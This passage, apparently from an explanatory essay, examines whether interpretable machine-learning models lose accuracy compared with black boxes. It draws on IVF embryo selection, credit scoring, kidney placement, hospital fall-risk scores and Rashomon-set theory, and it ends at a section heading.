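Ordinary IVF may already favour boys. *Changes in sex ratio from fertilization to birth in assisted-reproductive-treatment cycles* (2014) reports about 125 boys for every 100 girls after transfers at the blastocyst stage, compared with 103 after earlier transfers. When the laboratory had injected a sperm into each egg, the figures were 104 and 95. But the evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Assisted Reproductive Technologies on Human Sex Ratios* (2025) found more male than female blastocysts overall, but not among those with normal chromosomes. Although embryologists' grades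 are readable, researchers found these patterns by counting males and females.

The health of future children raises a harder problem. An embryo that is more likely to implant might also carry a higher risk of cancer in adulthood. Suppose a model selects embryo A over embryo B because A is more likely to implant, and the person who grows from A develops cancer at 30. Afnan and colleagues point out that the choice did not harm this person, who would not have existed if the clinic had transferred B. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Some, including Savulescu, hold that parents should still choose the child with the best chance of the best life.

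Whichever view is right, someone has to discover the link with cancer first, and a list of cell-division times would not reveal it. Afnan and colleagues recommend following the children for decades, which would be just as necessary with an interpretable model. They also acknowledge that ordinary selection by embryologists may carry the same unknown risk.

### Doctors, patients and "machine paternalism"

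Medicine has moved from doctors deciding for their patients towards shared decisions, in which the doctor explains the options and the patient's values count. An embryologist can tell a couple that one embryo has even, unfragmented cells and another does not, but if a black box chooses the embryo, neither the embryologist nor the couple can know why.

Afnan and colleagues fear that doctors will defer to the model, a problem they call "machine paternalism". Companies sell these models as aids and leave the final decision to the doctor. But people tend to become complacent about automation, and a doctor who overrules a model without a good reason may risk a lawsuit. Rudin has the same worry about judges who use COMPAS.

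They concede that patients need information about risks, benefits and how certain these are to make an autonomous choice, and that the basis of the prediction (cell symmetry and so on) is not relevant to that. A well-calibrated black box could give a couple a reliable estimate of their chances, which a readable but poorly calibrated score could not. The argument from patients' autonomy therefore supports calibration more than interpretability.

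The argument about doctors is stronger, because an embryologist has to know when to overrule the model. But Afnan and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe accepting a black box's recommendation as all-or-nothing. An embryologist could reject abnormal embryos first and use the black box only to choose between two blastocysts with equal grades. They also have no evidence that embryologists would defer less to a model they could interpret.

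Embryologists' judgements are not a high standard for a model to beat. Afnan and colleagues admit that these judgements are based on biologically meaningful features but are not very accurate at predicting a live birth. *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking* (2024) cites earlier studies that put embryologists' accuracy between 47% and 65%, and found that junior embryologists in particular often disagreed with one another. Embryologists can always give a reason for choosing an embryo, but that reason may have little to do with whether the embryo implants.

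Opacity also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. When a patient sues for negligence, experts assess whether the doctor's reasoning was medically sound. Afnan and colleagues doubt that this would be possible if the doctor had followed a model nobody understands, and they call the result a responsibility gap. With an interpretable model, experts could still make the assessment. Afnan and colleagues accept that the gap arises only where no law makes developers liable for their models' errors. A court could also ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the model, given how it had performed in trials.

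### Checking the model in the laboratory

Suppose changing a camera setting at a clinic makes the model treat embryos of one shape as if they had another. Afnan and colleagues argue that an embryologist who could see the model's reasoning might notice the error at once. One design they recommend would show which parts of a new embryo the network matches to parts of earlier embryos with known outcomes, so a plainly wrong match would alert the embryologist. With a black box, the clinic might not notice the problem until its success rate fell.

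If a model began to make errors after a clinic changed its camera, the clinic could take a long time to notice them from transfer outcomes. About 70% of the transferred embryos in Berntsen and colleagues' data did not lead to a heartbeat, so a failed transfer does not show that the model made a mistake. A trial completed before the camera changed would not reveal the errors either. This seems to be the best argument for interpretability in embryo selection, because it concerns errors in individual cases after testing has finished. Automatic checks on image quality would catch some of these errors, but only those that somebody had anticipated.

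Equipment affects how well these models work. *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection* (Lee, Natalwala and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that improved clinical pregnancy rates by 5–12% compared with manual ranking, but not at one of the 11 clinics, which had a low-quality microscope. Afnan and colleagues warn that a clinic may have to buy a particular incubator and use particular drugs and culture fluids to get the advertised performance, which would give the vendor power over prices. IVY's developers trained it only on videos from two incubators by the same manufacturer, and said it was unclear whether it would work with other incubators.

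Readable models can depend just as much on local conditions. Lee and colleagues note that culture conditions and patient populations may affect how embryos develop, so a formula based on cell-division times may also fail in another clinic. Embryologists there could at least see which times the formula uses and adjust them, but they would need local data to know by how much. Before using either kind of model, a clinic should validate it on its own patients.

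### If the black box were more accurate

Afnan and colleagues call the lack of randomised trials the most important ethical issue, and they want trials of interpretable models too. A trial that compared a model with embryologists' choices would show if the model's score was based only on age, because the model would then do no better than picking a couple's embryos at random. Large trials have appeared since, and *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (2026) reports that their results diverge.

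Their preference for interpretable models depends on accuracy. They write that there was no reason to expect a notable difference in performance, but that if there were one, other solutions to the ethical problems might be needed so that patients could benefit from the better predictions. Suppose a black box raised the success rate of first transfers from 40% to 45%. Refusing it would mean a failed first transfer for one more couple in 20, and it is hard to see how a clearer account of cell symmetry would make up for that.

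In 2021 they could not rule out such a difference for embryos. Their evidence came from tabular data and standard collections of other images, and as far as they knew, nobody had fully applied modern interpretable methods to IVF. They proposed a model in which separate networks would measure features of the embryo, an embryologist could check each measurement, and a short scoring system would combine the measurements. Lee and colleagues describe a simple model of this kind for three-day-old embryos. Software measures how long the embryo spends at the two-cell and three-cell stages, and a decision tree uses these two durations to place it in one of five categories.

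## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

Afnan and colleagues based part of their case for interpretable embryo models on results from tabular data, where researchers have compared interpretable and black-box models far more often. On many tabular datasets, a good GAM predicts about as well as boosted trees. A single small tree or a short set of rules can lose two or three percentage points of accuracy. A newer kind of black box now often beats boosted trees, which raises the accuracy that both kinds of interpretable model have to match.

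### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO supplied loan records for a competition in explaining black boxes. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, write that the organisers did not believe a model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data. Rudin's team compared seven models that predicted default from the 23 variables in the records. Five of them had these average results over ten test sets:

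| Model | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 73.1% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.792 | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 72.3% |
| Random forest | 0.757 | 69.7% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many separately grown trees. The two-layer additive model turns groups of related variables into subscores and then combines them, and people can read both steps. The additive model had the highest AUC, but AUCs typically varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between test sets, so the ranking of the top four models means little. Two smaller models did nearly as well. A decision tree with seven end points was right in about 72% of cases, and a GAM with 11 features had an AUC of 0.790.

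Logistic regression scored slightly higher than boosted trees, which suggests that these data contain few patterns that a weighted sum cannot capture. More tuning might have helped the boosted trees. Rudin's team considers the dataset a hard test for interpretable models because the organisers chose it for a competition about black boxes. But the dataset seems to cover only high-risk borrowers, about half of whom defaulted, and no model was right much more than 73% of the time. Interpretable and black-box models may differ more in accuracy on data that allow better predictions.

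### Better data from reading the model

The FICO competitors worked with the same fixed data, but in most projects the people who build a model can also improve the data, as Rudin and others did in their project on New York City's electrical grid.

Rudin and her colleagues had free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s and results from a new programme of manhole inspections, which were hard to combine in one database. They improved performance by more than the 1% difference between algorithms when they corrected errors in the data or false assumptions about how the records had come about, and then refitted the model. Rudin reports that the most accurate predictors they found were sparse models, which use few variables.

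Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, and a black box fitted to the corrected data would have benefited too. The project is therefore better evidence for using a readable model during development than for using one afterwards.

### Logistic regression, GAMs and boosted trees

In medicine, the usual interpretable model is logistic regression. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) covered 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage in AUC on average. In the 137 weaker comparisons, its average advantage was large enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. But the review counted single decision trees as machine learning, so it did not cleanly separate interpretable models from black boxes.

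Logistic regression can also fall well behind, as it did on the pneumonia data of the 1990s. A GAM can often make up the difference because its curves can bend. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, reproduce a comparison from the documentation of the software for the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the GAM made of boosted trees. It gives these AUCs:

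| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

On the income data, the EBM scores 0.021 higher than logistic regression and ties with XGBoost. The heart disease result looks less trustworthy. XGBoost scored well below logistic regression, probably because nobody had tuned it for a small dataset. When Liyanage and Thayasivam fitted the EBM to the heart data themselves, its AUC was 0.887 instead of 0.898. That difference of 0.011 is much larger than the gap between the EBM and XGBoost on either of the other tasks.

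The suppliers of the EBM software published this comparison, but others have reached similar conclusions. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared GAMs with black boxes on tabular data and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Decision trees and rule lists do less well. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which black boxes that combined many models were more accurate than trees and lists, though the loss from choosing an interpretable model was limited.

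Accuracy also varies among interpretable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and included no black box. The EBM was the most accurate overall, with a clear lead on numerical outcomes, such as prices. On yes-or-no outcomes its lead was slight, and most of the other methods were too close to rank. A comparison that leaves out the EBM may therefore overstate how much accuracy interpretable models lose.

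### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons test interpretable models against boosted trees or older black boxes. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train in advance, usually on a great many artificial tables. An analyst gives the network a table of past cases with known outcomes, along with the new cases, and gets predictions without further training. The TabPFN series is a well-known example. These models are even harder to inspect than boosted trees because the analyst never fits a separate model for the task.

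Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard with 51 datasets and 16 kinds of model, including the EBM. They found that boosted trees were still strong, that neural networks had caught up with them when given enough tuning time, and that foundation models did best on small datasets. By the end of October 2026 the leaderboard had 99 entries.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system used in chess. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a model with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give TabPFN-3 a rating of 1,626, which implies that it beats the random forest about 97% of the time. Their own foundation model reached 1,676 but ranked only 11th. The same model came 10th of 41 on BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets in which some tests use later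 periods or new groups of cases instead of a random sample.

Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A model that beat another by 0.001 in AUC on every dataset would have an enormous lead, although few users would notice the difference. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's:

(error − lowest error) / error × 100%.

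If the error is 1 minus the AUC, a model with an AUC of 0.80 has an error of 0.20. If the best model on the same dataset has an AUC of 0.81, matching it would reduce that error by 0.01, or 5%.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TabPFN-3, a foundation model, with CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree model in its tests. TabPFN-3 had the higher AUC on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting default, and it did better on six of seven for predicting how much of a loan the lender loses. If the two models were equally good, the chance of at least 13 wins out of 14 would be about one in 1,100, so TabPFN-3's advantage is very probably real. But the number of wins doesn't show whether the advantage is large enough to matter to a lender.

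A GAM that only matches the accuracy of boosted trees would probably be less accurate than TabPFN-3 on most of these credit datasets. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues wrote that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy, even on fixed datasets with a fixed measure of success. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence on boosted trees, but the claim needs testing again against foundation models.

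### Kidneys that are hard to place

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, studied when to offer a donated kidney out of priority order, a decision in which a few points of accuracy could matter a great deal. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States were not transplanted. The organisation that recovers a kidney normally has to offer it to patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates as refusals accumulate. Leaving the sequence can place a kidney faster but bypasses patients with higher priority, so the organisation should do it only for kidneys that it would otherwise struggle to place.

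The researchers predicted whether anyone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the sequence as twice as bad as removing an easy-to-place one. If *p* is the probability of early acceptance, keeping the kidney in the sequence has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and removing it has an expected loss of 0.5*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, so a kidney should stay in the sequence only if *p* is at least that high.

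The researchers estimated this probability with two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 if-then rules extracted from a random forest. For each rule and each end point of the tree, they used kidneys held out from training to estimate a range of plausible acceptance rates. A model recommended an action only if the whole range lay on one side of 2/3. For instance, one end point covers kidneys with a very poor score on the standard quality index, scarring in more than 20% of the filtering units, and damaged blood vessels. Its range is 3% to 7%, so the tree recommends leaving the sequence.

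If both models recommended the same action, or only one recommended anything, that action stood. If neither did, or they contradicted each other, the case went to XGBoost, which stood in for a human reviewer. The researchers tested the system on 21,574 kidneys:

| Recommendation from the interpretable models | Kidneys | Accuracy of the system | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action from both | 17,121 (79.4%) | 84.9% | 85.3% |
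| From the tree only | 1,689 (7.8%) | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| From the rule set only | 1,371 (6.4%) | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| None, or contradictory | 1,393 (6.5%) | 70.4% (by XGBoost) | 70.4% |
| All kidneys | 21,574 | 80.2% | 81.5% |

Overall, the system made about 13 more mistakes per 1,000 kidneys than XGBoost alone, and its average cost was 9.1% higher. The two interpretable models agreed in almost four out of five cases, and in those cases the rules were nearly as accurate as XGBoost. About three quarters of the extra mistakes came from the 14% of kidneys, mostly of middling quality, for which only one model made a recommendation.

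An organisation could avoid most of the loss by sending that 14% to XGBoost as well. Accuracy would then be about 81.2%, 0.3 percentage points below XGBoost alone, but the share of cases decided by readable rules would fall from 93.5% to 79%. Using the tree for every kidney would give an accuracy of 78.8%, still about five percentage points better than predicting from the standard quality index.

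The loss is not trivial. Among kidneys of reasonable quality that had gone unused, the interpretable system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079. It's unclear how many of the 159 additional kidneys would have reached a patient, because a flagged kidney may still not be transplanted.

Accuracy here also means agreement with past decisions, some of which may have been mistaken. The researchers had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with medical literature, and it proposed reversing eight. Six concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Recent studies found that these donors' kidneys often do well after a transplant, so doctors may have refused them needlessly. If XGBoost learned this pattern, part of its higher accuracy comes from predicting needless refusals, and nobody could discover that by reading its trees. Reading the rules also exposes simpler faults. For example,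 one of the printed rules applies only to kidneys recovered by 2019, so it can't help with new ones.

### Who gets the readable part?

The kidney system is a hybrid model, which uses readable rules for some cases and a black box for the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, print a hybrid for the Broward County data:

1. If the person has no prior offences and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
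2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior offences and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior offences and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
4. In all other cases, use a random forest.

The random forest makes the prediction for the hypothetical 22-year-old defendant with two prior offences, and for everyone else under 24. Older defendants with short records get a reason for their prediction that they can read and dispute.

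Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested four ways of building hybrids on three datasets, using many models of nearly equal accuracy for each combination. They measured how much the share of people whose predictions came from the rules differed by age group, gender and race. These gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. In several settings the gaps came close to 100 percentage points, with the rules covering nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With one of the methods, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants in Broward County than of other defendants.

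Chance also plays a part, because two hybrid models with nearly the same accuracy may differ on whether they use the rules or the black box for a particular person.

The group gaps are fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers capped the gap at five percentage points during training, the gaps on new data shrank and accuracy barely changed. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the gaps, so a developer has to know about them and choose to impose the cap. How much the gap matters depends on what happens to the unclear cases. A kidney sent to a doctor for review gets more attention than the others, but a defendant whose prediction comes from a random forest cannot dispute the reasons for it.

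### A hospital score that lost to XGBoost

A larger gap appeared in a study of falls in hospital. Once a shift, nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals score patients' fall risk by adding up points for 18 items such as age, medication and unsteady walking. Experts had chosen the points, and Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) used a program to find better ones in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*. The program had to keep the existing cut-offs and could not, for instance, give a patient of 80 fewer points for age than a patient of 65.

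The original score had an AUC of 0.86. A version with new points and some extra variables from patients' records reached 0.91, and XGBoost reached 0.94 with the same information. With the 18 items alone, the score with new points reached 0.90 and XGBoost reached 0.93, so the extra variables do not explain why XGBoost did better.

An AUC does not directly give a number of mistakes, but a few assumptions make the conversion possible. Suppose that a model's scores follow one bell curve for high-risk patients and another of the same width for low-risk patients, and that the hospital sets its cut-off halfway between the two peaks. The share of patients on the wrong side of the cut-off is then

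Φ(−*z*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and *z* is the number for which Φ(*z*) equals the AUC. An AUC of 0.94 gives *z* = 1.55 and a share of 13.6%. An AUC of 0.91 gives *z* = 1.34 and a share of 17.2%. The interpretable score would therefore make about 36 more mistakes per 1,000 patients. If 100 of the 1,000 were at high risk, the hospital would miss about 4 more of them and raise about 32 more false alarms. Under the same assumptions, the difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.81 would be about 9 mistakes per 1,000.

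The gap in this study may have little to do with predicting falls, however. Only 498 of about 54,000 admissions included a fall, partly because nurses take precautions with patients who seem likely to fall. The researchers therefore classified patients by the care they received. Patients who consistently received at least six intensive measures, such as bed alarms, in three days counted as high-risk, and those who received no more than one counted as low-risk. XGBoost was better at predicting what nurses did, and 108 of the patients who fell were in the low-risk group.

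The researchers also left out nearly all patients between the two extremes. As in the embryo studies, leaving out these hard cases almost certainly raised every model's AUC and may have changed the gap between the models.

The original score gives 5 points for a fall in the six months before admission, but the new one gives none, which hints that something is wrong with the labels. A nurse who read the new score would probably object. XGBoost may have similarly ignored earlier falls, but its users would not have seen this on the form.

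### How comparisons mislead

A comparison is unfair if one model gets less information or less tuning than another. In the kidney study, logistic regression used five variables while the decision tree and XGBoost used the full donor record, so its poor result is weak evidence about logistic regression as a method. An earlier study found that a GAM built from neural networks could outperform the EBM, another interpretable model. Billa's team attributes this to the earlier study's settings, which did not let the EBM use any pairs of variables. Studies that introduce a new method are especially prone to unfair comparisons, whether the method is interpretable or a black box.

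TabArena tries to prevent poor tuning by testing up to 200 random settings for each model, from ranges agreed with the model's developers where possible. Its best results come from averaging several versions of the same model. Averaging the curves of several GAMs produces another GAM, but averaging several trees produces a small forest, which is too complex to follow at a glance. The leaderboard score listed for a tree may therefore come from a forest that is harder to read than a single tree.

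Rudin objects to comparisons in which CART, a decision tree algorithm from 1984, represents all interpretable models. The kidney study used CART for its tree and did not try a GAM, so a different interpretable model might have narrowed the accuracy gap it found. But replacing CART with a newer tree algorithm might not help. In Billa and colleagues' tests, an algorithm that searches for the best possible small tree produced much smaller trees than the older approach, but it was slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long. Someone who wants more accuracy would do better to try an EBM.

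Leakage occurs when the data contain information about the answer that the model would not have in real use. If a patient's earlier admissions are in the training data and a later one is in the test data, boosted trees may in effect identify the patient from an unusual combination of details. A five-item score cannot do this, so the black box gets an unfair advantage. The kidney researchers avoided this problem by keeping both kidneys from a donor in the same part of the data. Leakage can also hide a real gap. If a billing code reveals the diagnosis, a single rule based on that code will be almost perfect, and a complex model cannot improve on it.

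Many standard datasets have problems of this sort. For TabArena, Erickson and colleagues checked 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. Rudin's 2024 paper cites a benchmark by McElfresh and others as evidence against a trade-off, but only 13 of that benchmark's 196 datasets met the TabArena criteria. Some of the rest failed only because they were too small, duplicated other datasets or lacked a suitable licence.

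Small test sets are another reason to doubt that models with similar scores are equally accurate. If a test set contains 200 people, half of them positive, chance can move an AUC of 0.80 by 0.06 in either direction. Testing both models on the same people helps, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores. Even so, a study of this size could miss a gap of 0.02, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not show that the models were equally good. The study could also show a gap where none exists.

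Even a large, clean benchmark uses fixed data, so it cannot measure gains like those the New York team made by correcting its records. A random test sample also does not show how well a model will perform next year. Rudin accepts that black boxes are useful during development for finding out what performance is possible. A hospital or lender can find this out by fitting an EBM, boosted trees and a foundation model to its own earlier records and testing all three on the most recent year.

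## Why might a simple model be as accurate as a complex one?

Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough good models, some of them are probably simple. Rudin and several co-authors have developed this theory, the main one, since 2019. It may explain why interpretable models and black boxes are so often equally accurate on tabular data, and it may help a lender judge, before testing any models, whether an interpretable one is likely to be as accurate. The argument works best for outcomes that are partly random, such as loan defaults and arrests, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the simple model or read it.

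### Breiman's two claims

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this observation the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people describe the same crime very differently. An analyst who wants to predict an outcome with a weighted sum of five variables out of 30 can choose the five in about 140,000 ways. Many of these choices usually come within 1% of the lowest error, but each suggests that different variables matter. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a very different decision tree with almost the same error. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate.

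Breiman, who had helped to create CART and had then developed random forests, also held that accuracy and simplicity conflict. The paper calls this the Occam dilemma and gives single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while forests get an F and an A+. These are some of the error rates behind the grades:

| Dataset | Random forest | Single CART tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
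| Glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

Breiman's advice was to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), disputed Breiman's claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict in a published comment. Hoadley's models had performed equally well with anywhere from 27 to 36 variables, and a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sides with Hoadley and argues that Breiman's other claim, that many models can be equally good, weakens the case for a conflict, because a simple model is likely to be among them. Rudin adds that Breiman saw a conflict partly because the simple models of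 the time were linear models and CART trees, which are weaker than GAMs and carefully optimised trees.

### From many good models to a simple one

The Rashomon set contains every model *f* of a given kind for which

L(*f*) ≤ L(best) + θ.

L is the error on the past cases, and θ is the extra error the analyst will accept. If the best tree misclassifies 30% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set of accurate models contains every tree that misclassifies at most 31%. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when this set contains no interpretable model.

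Models in the set can work very differently. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time in the FICO loan data to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk raised the error of the boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the error of the boosted trees by 3% and that of logistic regression by 23%.

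Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proved that under certain conditions a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. The proof has four steps:

1. Define the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. All models within a distance δ of a particular model form a "ball" around it.
2. Assume that every complex model lies within δ of a simple one. Every ball of radius δ then contains a simple model.
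3. Fit as many of these balls as possible into the Rashomon set without any overlap, like oranges in a crate. Their centres must be at least 2δ apart, so the largest number that fits is called the 2δ-packing number.
4. Since the balls don't overlap, each contains a different simple model. The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as there are balls.

For example, suppose a model predicts an arrest for everyone below some cut-off age. A complex model can use any cut-off, such as 24.37 years, but a simple one must use a whole number. Every complex model is within half a year of a simple one, so δ is 0.5 and each ball is a stretch of one year. If all cut-offs from 23.2 to 29.4 are good, six stretches fit in that range, and six simple models (24 to 29) are good. If only cut-offs from 24.3 to 24.7 are good, not even one stretch fits, and no simple model is good.

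The proof also requires the error to change gradually as the predictions change. Otherwise a bad model could make nearly the same predictions as a good one, and the good models might not fill any balls.

### How noise favours simple models

An outcome is noisy if people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes. Two defendants may have identical records, but one finds a job and the other doesn't. Noise shrinks the differences between models, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of cases, and then someone flips a random share ρ of the yes-or-no labels. The model now agrees with the label if it was right and the label stayed the same, or if it was wrong and the label flipped. Its observed accuracy is

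(1 − ρ)*a* + ρ(1 − *a*) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*a*.

For a complex model that is right 90% of the time and a simple one that is right 85% of the time, this gives:

| Share of labels flipped | Complex model | Simple model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| 0.2 | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| 0.4 | 58% | 57% | 1 point |

The smaller gap is also harder to detect. If the two models' predictions differ only on the 5% of cases that the simple model gets wrong and the complex one gets right, the original gap would be twice its standard error in a test on about 80 people. At ρ = 0.4, the test would need about 2,000 people for the smaller gap to be twice its standard error.

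Whether the loss of accuracy has really shrunk depends on the source of the noise. If chance events decide whether a person reoffends, nobody can predict them, and the complex model's real advantage is one point. If the noise comes from bad records, for instance because the police never caught some reoffenders, the complex model is still five points better at predicting who reoffends, but a test against those records shows only a one-point advantage.

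Noise can also lead analysts to choose simpler models, as *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.9 points for a model that is right 90% of the time and 1.6 points for one that is right 58% of the time. A program that searches through a huge number of complex models is then more likely to pick one that fits the past cases by luck and does worse on new ones. The analyst notices this when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler kind of model, such as shallower trees. A larger share of these simpler models are close to the best of their kind, so an even simpler model is more likely to be good enough.

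The fourth step holds because adding a level to a bad tree usually gives many more bad trees, so the bad ones multiply faster than the good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this for trees under certain assumptions, and in 19 datasets they found that the share of good models fell as the models became more complex. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. Part of that rise follows from the formula above, because flipping a quarter of the labels halves every gap between models, which has the same effect on the Rashomon set as doubling θ. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to the size of the set is mostly experimental.

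Breiman's table partly fits this account. The forest's lead is only 1.1 points on the diabetes data, where both models make many mistakes, and about nine points on the letters data, where the right answer is rarely in doubt. But both models also make many mistakes on the glass data, and there the gap is more than eight points. With 214 samples of six types of glass, the task is hard for reasons other than noise, so a high error rate alone doesn't show that a simple model will be as accurate as a complex one.

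### Where the argument can fail

Semenova and colleagues (2019) admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify. The simple models may all lie in one part of the space of functions, far from the good complex ones. Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption that the two are close by pointing out that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree, but that tree may be far too large to read.

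The theorem doesn't show that the simple models are interpretable, because "simple" means only that they come from a smaller class. Rudin illustrates the idea with polynomials, whose smoother neighbours have a lower degree. With 20 variables, a general polynomial of degree 10 has about 30 million terms and one of degree 5 has about 53,000. The second is much simpler, but nobody could read either. To support a claim about interpretable models, someone would have to show that short rule lists or GAMs with few curves lie close enough to the good models.

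The argument also doesn't apply to many tasks in which the label is nearly certain, such as recognising whether a photograph contains a chair. When a complicated rule fixes the labels exactly, very few models may fit well, and Rudin and colleagues accept that a simple model can then be less accurate. Some tasks with nearly certain labels are exceptions. For example, almost any method can recognise the digits in MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten numerals, because they look so different from one another.

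A simple surrogate model is trained on a black box's predictions, which contain no noise because the same input always gives the same output. The surrogate may therefore imitate the black box badly even though an equally simple model would predict the real outcomes as well as the black box does, so a poor surrogate is not evidence that the task needs a complex model.

To check indirectly for a large Rashomon set, Semenova and colleagues propose first running several standard methods. Similar results from very different methods suggest that many good models exist, so a search for an interpretable one is more likely to be worth the effort.

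### Finding the best small tree

Standard training programs may miss a good simple model even when one exists. CART builds a decision tree greedily, which means it makes the split that looks best at each step and never revises it. Suppose an alarm goes off when exactly one of two doors is open, and all four combinations of open and closed are equally common. Splitting on either door alone leaves the chance of an alarm at 50%. Because that split brings no immediate improvement, a greedy program may stop or split on something irrelevant, although a tree that used both doors would always be right.

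An optimal method searches for the tree that scores lowest on the measure CORELS uses for rule lists, except that the penalty λ applies to each end point of the tree. At λ = 0.01, the tree that asks about both doors scores 0.04, compared with 0.51 for a tree without questions. The search is difficult because there are so many candidate trees. With 100 yes-or-no variables, there are about 90 trillion full trees with three levels of questions and about 7 × 10²⁹ with four.

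Modern programs avoid building most of these trees. If a program has found a tree with a value of 0.30 and can prove that every tree starting with a question about sex has a value of at least 0.31, it can discard all of those trees without building them. One such proof uses the penalty of λ for each end point. Splitting a group creates at least two end points, which add at least 2λ to the tree's value, whereas leaving the group whole adds λ plus its mistakes as a share of all cases. Splitting therefore can't help if that share is less than λ. The program also stores the best subtree it finds for each group, so that it has to search only once. People under 25 with prior offences, for example, are the same group whichever question came first.

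With these methods and faster computers, optimal trees became practical for many datasets. The program GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find the tree with seven end points for the FICO data. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree. Their program searches thoroughly there and builds the lower levels greedily, which makes it more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods with almost no loss of accuracy.

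Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to ten points on some datasets. But Billa's team found their small optimal trees slightly less accurate than greedy ones. Tree size probably explains much of the difference. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), carefully tuned optimal trees were consistently more accurate than CART trees of limited depth. Without the limit, CART did much better with more data, but its trees were also larger. Optimisation is therefore most useful to someone who needs a small tree. A gain of one or two points would have closed the gap on Breiman's diabetes data but not on the letters data.

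Some programs can now list every good tree, such as the 1,365 best small trees for the Broward County data. Rudin and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because a judge or doctor could choose a tree that fits their knowledge of the field. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) treats having many good models as a problem, because models that score equally well in a test may use the data in very different ways. Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about up to 60% of those people. A defendant might reasonably ask why the court chose a tree that predicts an arrest when an equally accurate tree does not.

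### What a restriction costs

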